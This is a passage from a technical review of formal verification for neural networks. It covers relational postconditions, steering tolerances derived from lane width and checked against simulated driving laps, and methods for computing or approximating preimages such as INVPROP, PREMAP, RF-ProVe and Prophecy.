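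The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks did much worse. A 2026 benchmark has 50 monotonicity claims about them, and four tools found counterexamples to all 50. Ladner and colleagues had not yet received the proposers' description, so it is unclear which scores were supposed to rise or fall with which inputs. Because every claim is false, the benchmark does not test how well the tools prove monotonicity.

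### Encoding with auxiliary networks

Many verifiers accept one network, a box of inputs and a condition on the outputs. Boetius and Leue fit relational postconditions into this form by building one larger network with three parts:

1. An input network turns a point in a box into the inputs that the condition compares.
2. Identical copies of the original network each process one of those inputs.
3. A checking network turns the inputs and outputs into a single number, which is at least 0 exactly when the condition holds.

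For the cap on score changes, the box contains an input x and a list of changes, each between −δ and δ. The input network returns x and the changed input, clipped to the permitted range. The checking network returns ε minus the largest change in any score. For the mirrored image, the input network returns x and m(x), and the checking network returns t − |s + s'|.

Nobody trains the two auxiliary networks. The user builds them from linear operations and ReLUs, so they express the condition without any approximation.

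Boetius and Leue left experiments to future work, but the competition's cersyve benchmark uses a similar construction. It tests whether a controlled system that starts in a safe set of states stays there. Each file combines a safety certificate with the control policy and the system's equations of motion, so a verifier checks a single network. Three tools solved all 12 instances, with six proofs and six counterexamples. These networks have only two to six inputs.

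### Encoding with linked copies

VNN-LIB 2.0 offers a way to leave the network file alone. The query declares the network twice and uses `equal-to` to state that both declarations refer to the same file. After the version line, the mirror test for the small steering network with a tolerance of 1 degree is:

```
(declare-network steer
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output S real [1]))

(declare-network mirrored
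  (equal-to steer)
  (declare-input M real [2])
  (declare-output T real [1]))

(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.0))

(assert (== M[0] X[0]))
(assert (== M[1] (- X[1])))

(assert (or (> (+ S[0] T[0]) 1.0)
            (< (+ S[0] T[0]) -1.0)))
```

The two equations define the mirror, and the last assertion describes a failure. The correct answer is "unsat", since S and T always add up to 0.

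Roy and colleagues give two arguments against merging everything into one network file. The merged file isn't the file that will run in the car, and a verifier can't detect that the copies inside it are the same, so it can't reuse bounds from one copy for the other. They expect this reuse to make verification much faster but don't measure the speedup.

A related keyword, `isomorphic-to`, links networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. The postcondition might then require the two steering angles to differ by at most 1 degree on every input. A 2026 benchmark whose name suggests this kind of comparison has 50 instances based on ACAS Xu:

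| Tool | Proved | Violated | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 46 | 4 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 40 | 0 | 10 |
| Vibecheck | 34 | 4 | 12 |
| CORA | 28 | 4 | 18 |

No other tool has a result on it. Auxiliary networks remain the safer choice for users whose verifier can't read linked declarations.

### The cost of a second run

Either encoding doubles the number of ReLUs. If one copy has 20 undecided ReLUs, branch and bound may have to check about a million cases for one copy and about a trillion for two. A global condition makes this worse because its family covers the whole input domain, where more ReLUs are undecided.

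Bounding each run separately also ignores the limit on how much the inputs can differ between runs. Suppose each of the small classifier's two inputs can be anywhere from −1 to 1, but differs by at most 0.1 between the runs. Interval arithmetic puts A's score between 0 and 4 in each run, so A's score could apparently differ by up to 4 between them.

Athavale and colleagues' tool, TwoSafe, tracks both runs and the difference between them. In this example, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 can each differ by at most 0.2 between the runs. A ReLU never enlarges a difference, so h1 and h2 also differ by at most 0.2. A therefore differs by at most 0.4, although the true maximum is 0.2. TwoSafe represents the values and their differences as zonotopes, sets in which every value is a linear formula over shared unknowns. Zonotopes preserve more of the relationships between values than separate ranges do.

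The previous method for confidence-based global robustness handled networks with up to 15 ReLUs. TwoSafe handles networks with one layer of 500 ReLUs or six layers of 50, and up to 561 inputs. Its tests included a network that classifies particles at CERN and one that recognises a person's activity from a wearable device. Verifiers of local robustness can handle networks with thousands of neurons. The full DAVE-2 steering network is larger still, so a global guarantee for a network of that size is a long way off.

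Some relational conditions can be local. For example, a user can check the mirror condition for small pixel changes around one photograph. The original image determines the mirrored one, so the second run of the network adds ReLUs but no free variables.

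## How can a steering limit be derived from the width of the lane?

The 30- and 10-degree limits of earlier work were round numbers, and neither came with a calculation showing that a car within the limit stays on the road. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) work out how far a car can drift before it leaves its lane, calculate the steering error that would cause that drift, and use that error as the tolerance in a postcondition. They then compare the verifier's results with laps in CARLA, a driving simulator.

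### From metres to degrees

The simulated lane is 3.5 metres wide, and the car, a Tesla Model 3, is 2.164 metres wide with its mirrors. A centred car therefore has

(3.5 − 2.164) / 2 = 0.668 metres

of room on each side. To connect this distance with steering, Ghalan and colleagues use the bicycle model, which treats a car as if it had one front wheel and one rear wheel. Let v be the speed, L the distance between the axles and e a constant error in the angle of the front wheel, in radians. For small angles, the error turns the car at a rate of v × e / L, so after t seconds the car points away from the lane by an angle of

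v × e × t / L.

Its sideways speed is v times that angle. Adding up the sideways movement over T seconds gives a drift of

v² × T² × e / (2L).

With v = 8.94 metres per second (20 mph), L = 3.005 metres and T = 1.85 seconds, the drift is about 45.5 × e metres. It reaches 0.668 metres when e is 0.0147 radians, or 0.84 degrees. The networks return steering as a fraction of a 70-degree maximum, so the tolerance in their units is 0.84 / 70 = 0.0120.

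This is the angle of the road wheels. If the steering wheel turns 15 degrees for each degree at the road wheels, the tolerance at the steering wheel is 12.6 degrees. At 20 mph, the older 10-degree limit was therefore about right for a lasting error, while 30 degrees was far too loose.

The formula squares both the speed and the duration, so the tolerance changes quickly with either:

| Assumption changed | Tolerance in degrees |
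|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| The error lasts 1.5 seconds | 1.28 |
| The error lasts 2.7 seconds | 0.39 |
| The car travels at 40 mph | 0.21 |
| The car's centre may drift by half the lane's width | 2.20 |

The last row uses the definition of lane departure in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), which doesn't subtract the car's width. By that definition, half the car can be in the next lane before its position counts as unsafe, so Ghalan and colleagues' version is better.

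Even their version does not leave the car enough room to recover. After 1.85 seconds with a steering error of 0.84 degrees, the car points 4.6 degrees away from the lane's direction and moves sideways at 0.72 metres per second, so it would cross the line even if the error ended then.

### Why the error has a time limit

The formula assumes that nothing corrects the error, but a working steering network steers back when the car drifts. For example, Katz and colleagues' taxiing aircraft steers by −0.74 degrees for each metre it is off the centre line. With a constant 0.84 degrees added to its steering, the aircraft could settle 1.14 metres off centre. Without correction, the same error would carry Ghalan and colleagues' car about 20 metres sideways in ten seconds.

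*Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) derives an upper bound on this kind of lasting offset from a statistical model of perception errors. Ghalan and colleagues use a simpler method, in which T is the time an error lasts before the car either corrects it or leaves the lane. They set T to 1.85 seconds by finding the steering bias at which laps on the highway began to fail, and used the same value on the second road.

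### Two roads and four networks

The first road is a highway loop, driven in both directions. The second is a 1.42-mile lap of an urban arterial road with tighter corners. The measurements exclude its two intersections. A separate program holds the speed at 20 mph. The network receives images from one front camera and controls only the steering, five times a second.

Each road has two networks, one trained only in clear conditions and the other in clear conditions, fog, night and low sun. The networks have between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLUs, and each learned from a larger network that nobody tried to verify. Low sun was the strongest disturbance on the arterial because it puts the whole road in the shadow of the terrain.

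For each camera position, the simulator renders a clear image and a degraded one. The family of inputs consists of all the blends of the two:

x(k) = clear image + k × (degraded image − clear image), for k from 0 to 1.

If a lane marking has a brightness of 0.8 in the clear image and 0.5 in fog, it has a brightness of 0.68 at fog strength k = 0.4. Because k is the only free variable, the verifier avoids the huge pixel ball needed to reach from a daytime image to a night-time one. It divides the range of k into 16 pieces and bounds the steering on each. With only four pieces, one of the bounds was 7% above the tolerance. Using more pieces helped far more than adjusting the slopes of the linear bounds.

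### A limit on the average

Ghalan and colleagues tried a postcondition that limited the change in steering on every image, but dropped it because it rejected networks that drove well. It also ranked two test cases in the wrong order, which no choice of limit could fix.

Under the bicycle model, a steering error that lasts for one control step, or 0.2 seconds, would have to be about 4.1 degrees to move the car 0.668 metres within 1.85 seconds. A limit of 0.84 degrees on every image is therefore about five times too strict for such a brief error, which helps explain the failure.

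The final postcondition limits the average instead. At camera position p, let D_p be the network's steering on the blended image minus its steering on the clear image. With P positions along the route, the condition is

−0.0120 ≤ (D_1 + D_2 + ... + D_P) / P ≤ 0.0120.

The steering limit must hold for every combination of strengths, and each position can have a different strength. The arterial has 133 positions, so even ten strengths per position would give 10^133 combinations.

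This postcondition links 133 runs of the network, but the verifier can check it in a few minutes on one graphics processor. Because the strengths are independent, the largest possible average is the average of the largest values, so the verifier can bound each position separately and average the results.

### How the proofs compare with driving

Each network drove three laps in each condition, with the fog, night or low sun at full strength. That makes 16 test cases, but the proofs for the four in clear conditions are trivial because the images are unaltered. The table shows the farthest the car strayed from the centre of its lane in the other twelve. The permitted maximum is 0.67 metres.

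| Road and training | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | stayed in lane (0.40 m), proved | left lane, refused | left lane, refused |
| Highway, all four conditions | stayed in lane (0.11 m), proved | stayed in lane (0.26 m), proved | stayed in lane (0.16 m), proved |
| Arterial, clear only | left lane, refused | left lane, refused | left lane, refused |
| Arterial, all four conditions | stayed in lane (0.59 m), refused | stayed in lane (0.30 m), refused | stayed in lane (0.67 m), proved |

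The verdicts match the driving results in all six highway cases and four of the six arterial cases. No network with a proof left its lane, and in the two cases that disagree, the network stayed in its lane without a proof.

Ten out of twelve is less impressive than it sounds, because six of the driving results were certain in advance. Ghalan and colleagues verified the networks trained on all four conditions only after those networks had driven successfully in all four. A rule that needs no mathematics, "a network drives successfully in exactly the conditions it trained on", agrees with the driving in eleven cases. It is wrong only about the highway network that drives successfully in fog without having trained on it, and the verifier gets that case right.

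The verdicts also don't correspond to the distances. On the arterial, the network with a proof for low sun used all the room it had in that condition, but it had no proof for night, when it used less than half.

One reason may be that D_p measures only the change from the network's steering on clear images. Ghalan and colleagues say that they use this steering as a reference without assuming it is correct, and that the laps in clear conditions test it. But this network already strays up to 0.40 metres in clear conditions. If fog or shadow pushes it further in the same direction at the same bend, only 0.27 metres remain, and the tolerance should be 0.34 degrees.

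### Failures at intermediate strengths

For four of the arterial cases, the study reports where in the family the average is worst. The table gives that average as a multiple of the tolerance, so a value above 1 or below −1 violates the postcondition.

| Training and condition | Full strength | Worst single strength | Worst mixture of strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear only, fog | 0.69 | 1.01 at k = 0.41 | not given |
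| Clear only, low sun | 0.37 | 1.87 at k = 0.60 | not given |
| All four, fog | within limit | within limit | 1.179 |
| All four, night | within limit | within limit | −1.210 |

The network trained only in clear conditions would have passed in both fog and low sun if only the full-strength images had been checked. Steering doesn't change steadily as the image darkens or the fog thickens, so the largest deviation can occur at an intermediate strength, which is a good reason to verify the whole range.

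Ghalan and colleagues go further and say that the failures in these two cases lay between the test cases "the whole time". The laps don't support this, because the car left its lane in full-strength fog and full-strength low sun, where the average was well within the limit, and nobody has driven at strengths of 0.41 or 0.60. The verifier's verdict was correct, but it was based on images that the car never received.

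The same seems to be true of the highway network that was trained only in clear conditions and failed in low sun. No single strength pushed its average over the limit, but a mixture did. If that is right, the average at the strength used in the drive was within the limit in three of the five cases where the car left its lane. The verdicts were still right because the family of inputs covered more than the car encountered, which made up for a lenient average. Ghalan and colleagues plan to run drives at the intermediate strengths.

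The last two rows of the table explain the disagreements. Suppose a route has two positions. Thin fog changes the steering by +2 units at the first and −1 at the second, and thick fog changes it by −1 at the first and +2 at the second. In uniform fog of either kind, the average change is 0.5 units. With thin fog at the first position and thick fog at the second, it is 2 units.

The arterial network that trained in all four conditions has the same weakness in fog and at night. For each of these conditions, the study found an actual mixture of strengths at which the network's steering breaks the limit, so neither failed proof is due to loose bounds. Ghalan and colleagues reply that the proof addresses a different and broader question than the laps do.

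That is a fair defence of the verifier, but the larger question may not be worth asking. The positions are about 14 metres apart, and the worst mixture can switch between thin and thick fog from one to the next, with whichever pushes the steering in the same direction each time. A user who cares about uniform fog could reuse the existing bounds by averaging them over all the positions for each of the 16 pieces of the range, then taking the worst of the 16 averages. This covers every uniform strength without any new bound propagation, though the bounds may be too loose to give a proof.

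### How much depends on 1.85 seconds?

The value of T came from the highway laps, so the six agreements on the highway aren't an independent test of it. Ghalan and colleagues reply that the exact value hardly matters. Every highway verdict stays the same over a range of T in which the largest value is 1.7 times the smallest, even though the tolerance changes almost threefold over that range. The range includes 1.5 seconds, a typical time for a driver to react to a surprise.

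They make no such claim for the arterial, where several results are close to the limit. With T = 1.84 seconds, the value of 1.01 for fog would fall just within the limit. With T = 1.5 seconds, the limit would be 52% larger, and the mixtures at 1.179 and −1.210 would also be acceptable. The two cautious refusals might then become proofs, which would agree with the driving results. But the network trained only in clear conditions might also receive a proof for fog, even though it leaves its lane on every lap in fog. That depends on whether its worst mixture of strengths would still exceed the larger limit.

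### What an average can hide

Averaging over a whole lap lets steering errors in opposite directions cancel, even when they occur far apart. If the car steers too far left in one bend and too far right in another a kilometre later, the errors cancel in the average even though the car leaves its lane twice. Ghalan and colleagues defend the cancellation by saying that a spike that reverses within a few frames also disappears from the car's path, but this holds only for quick reversals.

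A large error on a short stretch can also have little effect on the average over a long route. Suppose the deviation is five times the tolerance at ten consecutive positions on the arterial and zero at the other 123. The average is then 50 / 133, or 0.38 of the tolerance, so the postcondition holds even though the car would leave its lane in less than a second, according to the formula used to set the tolerance.

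Limiting the average error over every stretch of 1.85 seconds, or about nine control steps, would match the derivation more closely. This limit would still allow brief spikes but would rule out a lasting error in one bend. It would require about eight times as many images, because the positions in the study are 1.6 seconds apart.

Tests of other driving networks confirm that average error can be a misleading measure. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) compares two networks with similar average steering errors on recorded images. One drove successfully, while the other crashed in every trial. The second network had made one large, brief error in a turn, which hardly affected its average.

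### Small errors that add up

In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) derived a steering tolerance from lane departure. They considered a drift of 1 metre safe and assumed a speed of 30 km/h and a steering error lasting 2.7 seconds, a cautious estimate of a driver's reaction time. This gave a tolerance of about 2.5 degrees.

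That figure matches a car that travels 22.5 metres in 2.7 seconds along a straight line 2.5 degrees off course. An error in the angle of the front wheels keeps turning the car, so an error of the same size takes it further off course. With the same numbers and the Tesla's wheelbase, Ghalan and colleagues' formula gives 0.68 degrees at the road wheels.

Ul Haq and colleagues applied their limit to the average absolute error, so that errors in opposite directions couldn't cancel. They tested three networks from the Udacity contest in 90 simulated scenarios each. They first measured each network's errors on images from a correctly driven route, then let the network drive.

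| Result on the images | Drove acceptably | Drifted too far |
|---|---|---|
| Error within the limit | 44 | 150 |
| Error over the limit | 2 | 74 |

More than three quarters of the passes on images were therefore misleading, while a failure on images almost always meant a failure on the road. The two exceptions were close to the limits, and the car stayed within bounds only because the road was short. In another scenario, the steering error was below 1 degree on every image, but the car drifted more than 1.5 metres from the centre of the lane.

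The difference arises because a network's steering changes what its camera sees next. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that a test on recorded images uses situations an expert driver got into, while a network that drives has to deal with the situations its own driving creates. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) calls the result a "snowball effect", in which deviations that look harmless over four seconds can grow into failures over several minutes.

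Ghalan and colleagues' proofs have the same gap. The team checked that their images matched those the networks received while driving, but the family contains only blends from fixed camera positions. If fog causes the car to drift half a metre to the right, the view from there is a new image, and the proofs don't cover the network's response to it.

### Blended fog and simulated roads

A blend of a clear image and a foggy one isn't the same as thinner fog. Fog hides distant objects more than near ones, because the light passes through more of it. Suppose full-strength fog leaves 60% of the contrast at 10 metres and 8% at 50 metres:

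| Image | Contrast at 10 m | Contrast at 50 m |
|---|---|---|
| Full-strength fog | 60% | 8% |
| Half-strength blend | 80% | 54% |
| Fog of half the density | 77% | 28% |

The blend is accurate for the nearby road but leaves distant lane markings almost twice as clear as they should be. A blend of day and night is even stranger because it shows daylight and headlight beams together.

Ghalan and colleagues tried a physical formula for fog. Its images resembled the simulator's but affected the network far more strongly. They also considered pairs of real photographs, but these came from separate drives and differed in viewpoint as well as weather. They left out rain because the simulator draws it partly at random, which two fixed images can't represent.

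These are good reasons to take the two end images from the simulator, but they don't show that the blends between them produce the same steering as real intermediate conditions. The peaks at 0.41 and 0.60 depend entirely on the blends. Driving through thinner simulated fog would test the peak at 0.41 directly.

All the evidence comes from one simulated car at one speed. Ghalan and colleagues present a proof as one part of a safety argument and say that it doesn't approve a vehicle for the road. In a follow-up, they trained 16 more networks for all four conditions and drove 83 laps under a stricter standard. No network passed, which shows how narrow the success on the arterial was. Every network that reached the fog test failed it, so the refusal in fog may point to a real weakness even though the original network stayed in its lane.

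### Checking the car's path directly

Instead of setting one steering limit for the whole route, one can verify the motion itself, as Katz and colleagues did for their taxiing aircraft. Each cell in their grid of positions and headings has its own range of steering angles. They marked every cell off the runway, then marked every cell from which some angle in its range could lead to a marked cell, and repeated this second step until no new cells were marked. An aircraft that starts in any of the remaining cells can never leave the runway.

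This method needs neither a value of T nor an average. A large steering angle is acceptable in the middle of the runway if the next cells allow a recovery, while a small one near the edge may not be. The method also accounts for the new view after each movement, because the image generator produces images for every cell. A marked cell may be safe, since the ranges can be wider than the true ones.

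It is hard to build an image generator that is both realistic and simple enough to verify. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, train a generator whose free variables are physical conditions, such as lighting, each with a known range. The conditions can change at every step, as in Ghalan and colleagues' family. Akinwande and colleagues tested their verification method on emergency braking. With an older generator for greyscale images, the method classified every starting state as either safe or failing, whereas the best previous tool had left 38% unclassified. With their own generator for colour images, it classified just over 80%, the first results for that version of the problem. Braking is a simpler task than steering through bends, so these results don't yet give a comparable proof for lane keeping.

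*Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to predict the set of positions a car could reach, in order to speed up the calculation of its path. It uses a bicycle model that includes tyre forces, which the simpler model ignores. The prediction is approximate and can miss a position, so the result is no longer a strict proof.

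A postcondition can also come from a safety proof. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) proves that a car in straight-line highway driving stays safe indefinitely if its control commands satisfy certain formulas, and then requires a network's output to satisfy those formulas. The study used them to identify all the unsafe behaviour of two trained networks.

In some cars, the network only estimates the car's position, and an ordinary formula computes the steering. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) analyses a lane-keeping system of this kind, in which the network estimates the distance from the centre of the lane and the difference in heading. The postcondition can limit the error in those estimates. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) describes "perception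 contracts", limits on this error chosen so that the whole system is provably safe. It also warns that a network may exceed the limits in an environment unlike the one where engineers measured them.

These limits apply to one output at a time, but whether a car stays in its lane depends on a sequence of outputs. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) compute the weakest condition on such sequences that guarantees safety. It permits every sequence from which the rest of the system can recover, so it doesn't reject any network unnecessarily. Their example is an autonomous aircraft with a camera. Engineers can use the condition to monitor the system while it runs, and can extract simpler requirements from it for training and testing individual networks.

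## Can the family of inputs be computed from the predicate?

A user can also fix only the postcondition and have a program look for inputs on which it holds. The full set of such inputs is the postcondition's preimage:

preimage of Q = every permitted input x for which Q(N(x)) is true.

In the small network with classes A, B and C, A has the highest score exactly when x1 − x2 is greater than 0.5, so the preimage of "A has the highest score" is the set of points on one side of the line x1 − x2 = 0.5. In a box with radius r around the seed (1, 0), x1 − x2 is at least 1 − 2r, so the box lies inside the preimage whenever r is below 0.25.

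A stricter postcondition has a smaller preimage:

| Postcondition | Preimage | Largest radius around (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| C is not the answer | every input | no limit |
| A is the answer | x1 − x2 > 0.5 | just under 0.25 |
| A leads B by at least 0.5 | x1 − x2 ≥ 0.75 | 0.125 |

In program logic, the preimage is called the weakest precondition because it is the least restrictive condition on the input that guarantees the postcondition. The strongest postcondition describes exactly the outputs the network can produce on a given family of inputs. For the small steering network with changes of up to 0.2, it is −4 ≤ s ≤ 4.

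In *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) compute a ReLU network's output exactly over two-dimensional slices of the input space. The network divides each slice into polygons, and within each polygon its output is a linear function of the input. For an ACAS Xu collision-avoidance network, this gives a map of the advice for each position of the other aircraft. One map has a band of positions, behind and to the left, where the network advises a weak left turn towards the other aircraft. A person can spot this error on the map without having written a postcondition that forbids it.

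### Why a guarantee needs a set inside the preimage

The number of linear pieces can grow exponentially with the number of inputs and ReLUs, so most methods approximate the preimage. A set inside the preimage is a valid family because every input in it satisfies the postcondition, but a set that encloses the preimage may also contain inputs that violate it.

An enclosure is useful if it contains all the failures instead, because every input outside it must then satisfy the postcondition. In the small network, A fails to win when x1 − x2 ≤ 0.5. If a program can show only that all failures have x1 − x2 ≤ 0.7, the user still knows that A wins whenever x1 − x2 > 0.7.

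The shape of the enclosure determines how many inputs lie outside it. Suppose both inputs range from −1 to 1. The points (−1, −1) and (1, 1) both fail, so the smallest axis-aligned box containing all the failures is the whole input range.

### INVPROP

*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) presents INVPROP, an algorithm that encloses a preimage with linear constraints. For each constraint, the user chooses a weighted sum of the inputs, and INVPROP finds a lower bound on that sum over the preimage. Ordinary bound propagation can't do this well because it ignores the condition on the outputs and uses only the limits on the inputs.

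INVPROP adds the output condition to the sum, multiplied by a number γ that is never negative. To enclose the inputs on which B ties with or beats A, for example, it can look for a lower bound on

x2 − x1 + γ × (2h2 − 1).

The bracket is the margin A − B, which is zero or negative on every failing input. On those inputs the whole expression is therefore at most x2 − x1, so any lower bound on it is also a lower bound on x2 − x1. With γ = 0 the bound is −2, which follows from the input range alone. With γ = 0.5 the expression becomes x2 − x1 + h2 − 0.5. This is at least −0.5 because h2 is never less than x1 − x2, so every failing input has x1 − x2 ≤ 0.5, which is the exact border.

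INVPROP searches for good values of γ and good slopes for the linear bounds on each ReLU. It also uses the output condition to narrow the ranges of hidden values. In this example, h2 can reach 2 over the whole input range but only 0.5 on a failing input. A narrower range in one layer can help narrow the ranges in both earlier and later layers, so the algorithm goes through the network repeatedly. The amount of computation grows with the square of the number of layers, whereas for ordinary bound propagation it grows in proportion to the number of layers.

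Kotha and colleagues tested INVPROP on a controller for a simple moving object with a position and a speed. The task was to enclose all the states from which the object would be inside an obstacle ten steps later. With 40 cuts, INVPROP took 18 seconds and produced an enclosure about 1.46 times as large as the true set. The best earlier tool took 43 seconds and produced one about 4,000 times as large as the true set.

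The same idea helps with ordinary verification, where the negated postcondition serves as the output condition. On 200 MNIST problems, adding INVPROP to α,β-CROWN raised the number of proofs from 149 to 154. On an object-detection network with 167,000 neurons, it solved 6 of the 116 hardest cases in addition to the 48 that α,β-CROWN had already solved. These gains are much smaller than those on the controller.

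Kotha and colleagues expect INVPROP to work best with axis-aligned boxes when inputs have many dimensions. In the small network, a box of this kind left nothing in the complement, so the complement may be of little use to someone who wants a safe family of images.

### Filling the preimage with simple regions

PREMAP, a tool by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PREMAP*, can build a set inside the preimage directly. It starts from a linear lower bound on the margin and keeps the inputs where that bound is positive. In the small network,

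A − B ≥ 2α × (x1 − x2) − 1,

where α is the slope of the lower line for h2. With α = 1, the bound is positive on the whole preimage, and with α = 0 it is positive nowhere. For larger networks, PREMAP splits the problem into smaller regions and adjusts the slopes to make the volume it keeps as large as possible.

The volume also shows what share of a family satisfies the postcondition, which an ordinary verdict does not. In one of the paper's examples, a network assigns a vehicle's position to one of four parking lots. A user can require it to output "lot 1" for at least 90% of the positions in the first lot.

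Upright boxes are easier to read than regions with slanted sides, but they fit a slanted border badly. If both inputs of the small network range from −1 to 1, the largest box inside the preimage of "A wins" covers only half of it and does not contain the seed (1, 0). Three boxes can cover 75%, seven 87.5% and fifteen about 94%.

In *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2026) accept a small error in return for fewer boxes. Their program, RF-ProVe, runs the network on 20,000 random inputs and trains decision trees to predict whether the postcondition holds. Each tree divides the inputs into boxes by repeatedly splitting them on conditions such as x1 > 0.3. The program selects the boxes in which every sampled input satisfied the postcondition and tests them on fresh random inputs.

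Suppose the user wants at least a share R of each box to satisfy the postcondition, and accepts a probability δ of wrongly approving a box. The number of successful tests needed is

n = ln δ / ln R.

With R = 99.5% and δ = 0.1%, n is 1,379. If less than 99.5% of a box were good, the chance of 1,379 successes in a row would be below 0.1%.

A statistical guarantee from random tests is weaker than a proof. In the small network, the answer is A on 99.93% of the box of radius 0.26 around (1, 0), but the corner (0.74, 0.26) is a counterexample. The box would pass 1,379 random tests about 36% of the time, and the statistical guarantee would be correct even though class invariance fails.

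The table compares RF-ProVe with PREMAP on an aircraft collision-avoidance system and three control tasks. Coverage is the estimated share of the preimage that lies inside the regions.

| Task | PREMAP: regions | Coverage | Time | RF-ProVe: regions | Coverage | Time | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 15 | 90.8% | 12.8 s | 15 | 90.5% | 0.3 s | 0.06% |
| Balancing a pole | 66 | 75.5% | 32 s | 22 | 76.8% | 4.5 s | 0.3% |
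| Lunar landing | 97 | 75.1% | 85 s | 42 | 75.6% | 59 s | 0.3% |
| Rejoining a formation | 1,002 | 78.7% | 656 s | 136 | 90.1% | 66 s | 0.3% |

An exact method needed 131 regions and almost two hours on the collision-avoidance networks. Without the fresh tests, RF-ProVe's error on lunar landing rose from 0.3% to 3.5%.

The guarantees are weaker than they look, partly because the 0.1% chance of approving a bad box applies to each box separately. If the program tested 1,000 bad boxes, it could be expected to approve one. Dividing δ by 1,000 would fix this and only double the number of tests per box, to 2,757. RF-ProVe also skips the fresh tests when a box already contains 1,379 of the original samples, but those samples aren't an independent check because the tree selected the box based on their passing.

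A separate theorem addresses coverage, but the experiments don't meet its conditions. At the tree depth used, it requires more than 1.4 million samples for a network with just two inputs, and this number grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The coverage figures are estimates from 10,000 random inputs. Marzari and colleagues left out image inputs, which they consider less meaningful for this kind of safety analysis, so RF-ProVe remains untested on camera-based steering.

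### Preconditions from activation patterns

Another approach, from *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019), generalises from a single input by recording which of the network's ReLUs are on (positive) and which are off (zero). Inputs with the same pattern all go through the same linear function, so the pattern can be written as a list of linear inequalities on the inputs.

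At the seed (1, 0), both ReLUs of the small network are on, which means x1 + x2 > 0 and x1 − x2 > 0. This doesn't guarantee A, since (0.6, 0.4) has the same pattern and gets B. The program therefore adds the postcondition, which for this pattern is x1 − x2 > 0.5. It then tries dropping conditions one at a time, using a verifier to check that the rest still guarantee A. Here it can drop both on/off conditions and recover the whole preimage.

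In a larger network, a full pattern usually describes a tiny region. For one ACAS Xu network, the researchers proved 3,600 preconditions for "clear of conflict", the advice not to turn. Together these covered 5,532 recorded inputs, an average of about 1.5 each.

A pattern in a single late layer covers more inputs, because many different patterns in the earlier layers can lead to it. A decision tree found one such pattern in the fifth layer that matched 109,417 of the 384,221 recorded inputs. To use it in a proof, the researchers had to narrow it until it constrained 48 of the layer's 50 ReLUs. They then split the proof of an existing ACAS Xu property into two parts, one showing that the inputs lead to the pattern and the other that the pattern leads to the advice. The two parts took 7 minutes together, compared with 31 minutes for a direct proof.

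An engineer can't learn much from a list of 48 on/off states, so the researchers also looked for boxes of ordinary inputs. In one box, the other aircraft is between 31,900 and 37,976 feet away, the angles and speeds have specified ranges or values, and the advice is "clear of conflict". They also found that at one distance and pair of angles, neither aircraft's speed affects that advice. Aviation experts confirmed that this property was valid and new to them.

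*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) automates the method and allows thresholds other than zero, such as h2 > 0.5. Its tool proved a rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds, and the rule fits 4,332 MNIST training images. However, the rule constrains a layer of ten neurons, apparently the ten digit scores. It requires the score for 5 to be above 2,202.6 and the scores of eight rivals to be below 1,779, so the tool only had to rule out 9. A rule for the digit 2 in an earlier layer was more informative but harder to prove. After 20 minutes, the tool had ruled out six of the nine other digits and timed out on the rest.

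The proof may cover only part of the rule, because the tool limits every pixel to the range found in the training images that fit the rule. A new image outside those ranges has no guarantee. If the proof fails, the tool narrows the region, if necessary to a single training image, where a proof always succeeds.

For a numerical output, Prophecy has the same weakness as a constant steering limit, because one interval has to cover inputs with different correct outputs. In an example about aircraft-wing noise, the researchers wanted each prediction to be within 0.192 of the correct value. Nobody knows that value for every input in the region, so they used one interval for the whole region, from 0.192 below the lowest output on the matching training inputs to 0.192 above the highest.

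The tool also extracted rules from CLIP, a large model that matches images with captions, but didn't prove them. One rule was meant to identify images that CLIP classifies correctly, and CLIP was right on 67% of the test images that satisfied it. The published percentages imply that CLIP classified 100 of the 149 test images correctly, also 67%, so the rule was no better than accepting every image.

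### Which pixels may vary?

*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) uses the usual ball around a seed but holds some features fixed. The user sets the radius ε and a tolerance δ for the output, with δ = 0 if the output is a class. VeriX goes through the features one at a time, letting each vary along with those already freed, and a verifier checks whether the output stays within the tolerance. If it does, the feature stays free. Otherwise, VeriX fixes the feature at its seed value and keeps the counterexample, which shows how a change could alter the answer.

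The fixed features are called the explanation. The table gives the explanation for the seed (1, 0) in the small classifier and in the small steering network, s = 10 × (h1 − h2).

| ε | Class must stay A | Angle may move by at most 5 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | nothing fixed | nothing fixed |
| 0.3 | x1 or x2, whichever VeriX checks last | x2 |
| 0.6 | x1 and x2 | x2 |

Both networks compute the same hidden values, so the differences come from the outputs and their postconditions. The class depends on x1 − x2, and changing either input alone by 0.3 doesn't change the class. The angle doesn't depend on x1 when x2 is 0, so x1 can vary freely in every row.

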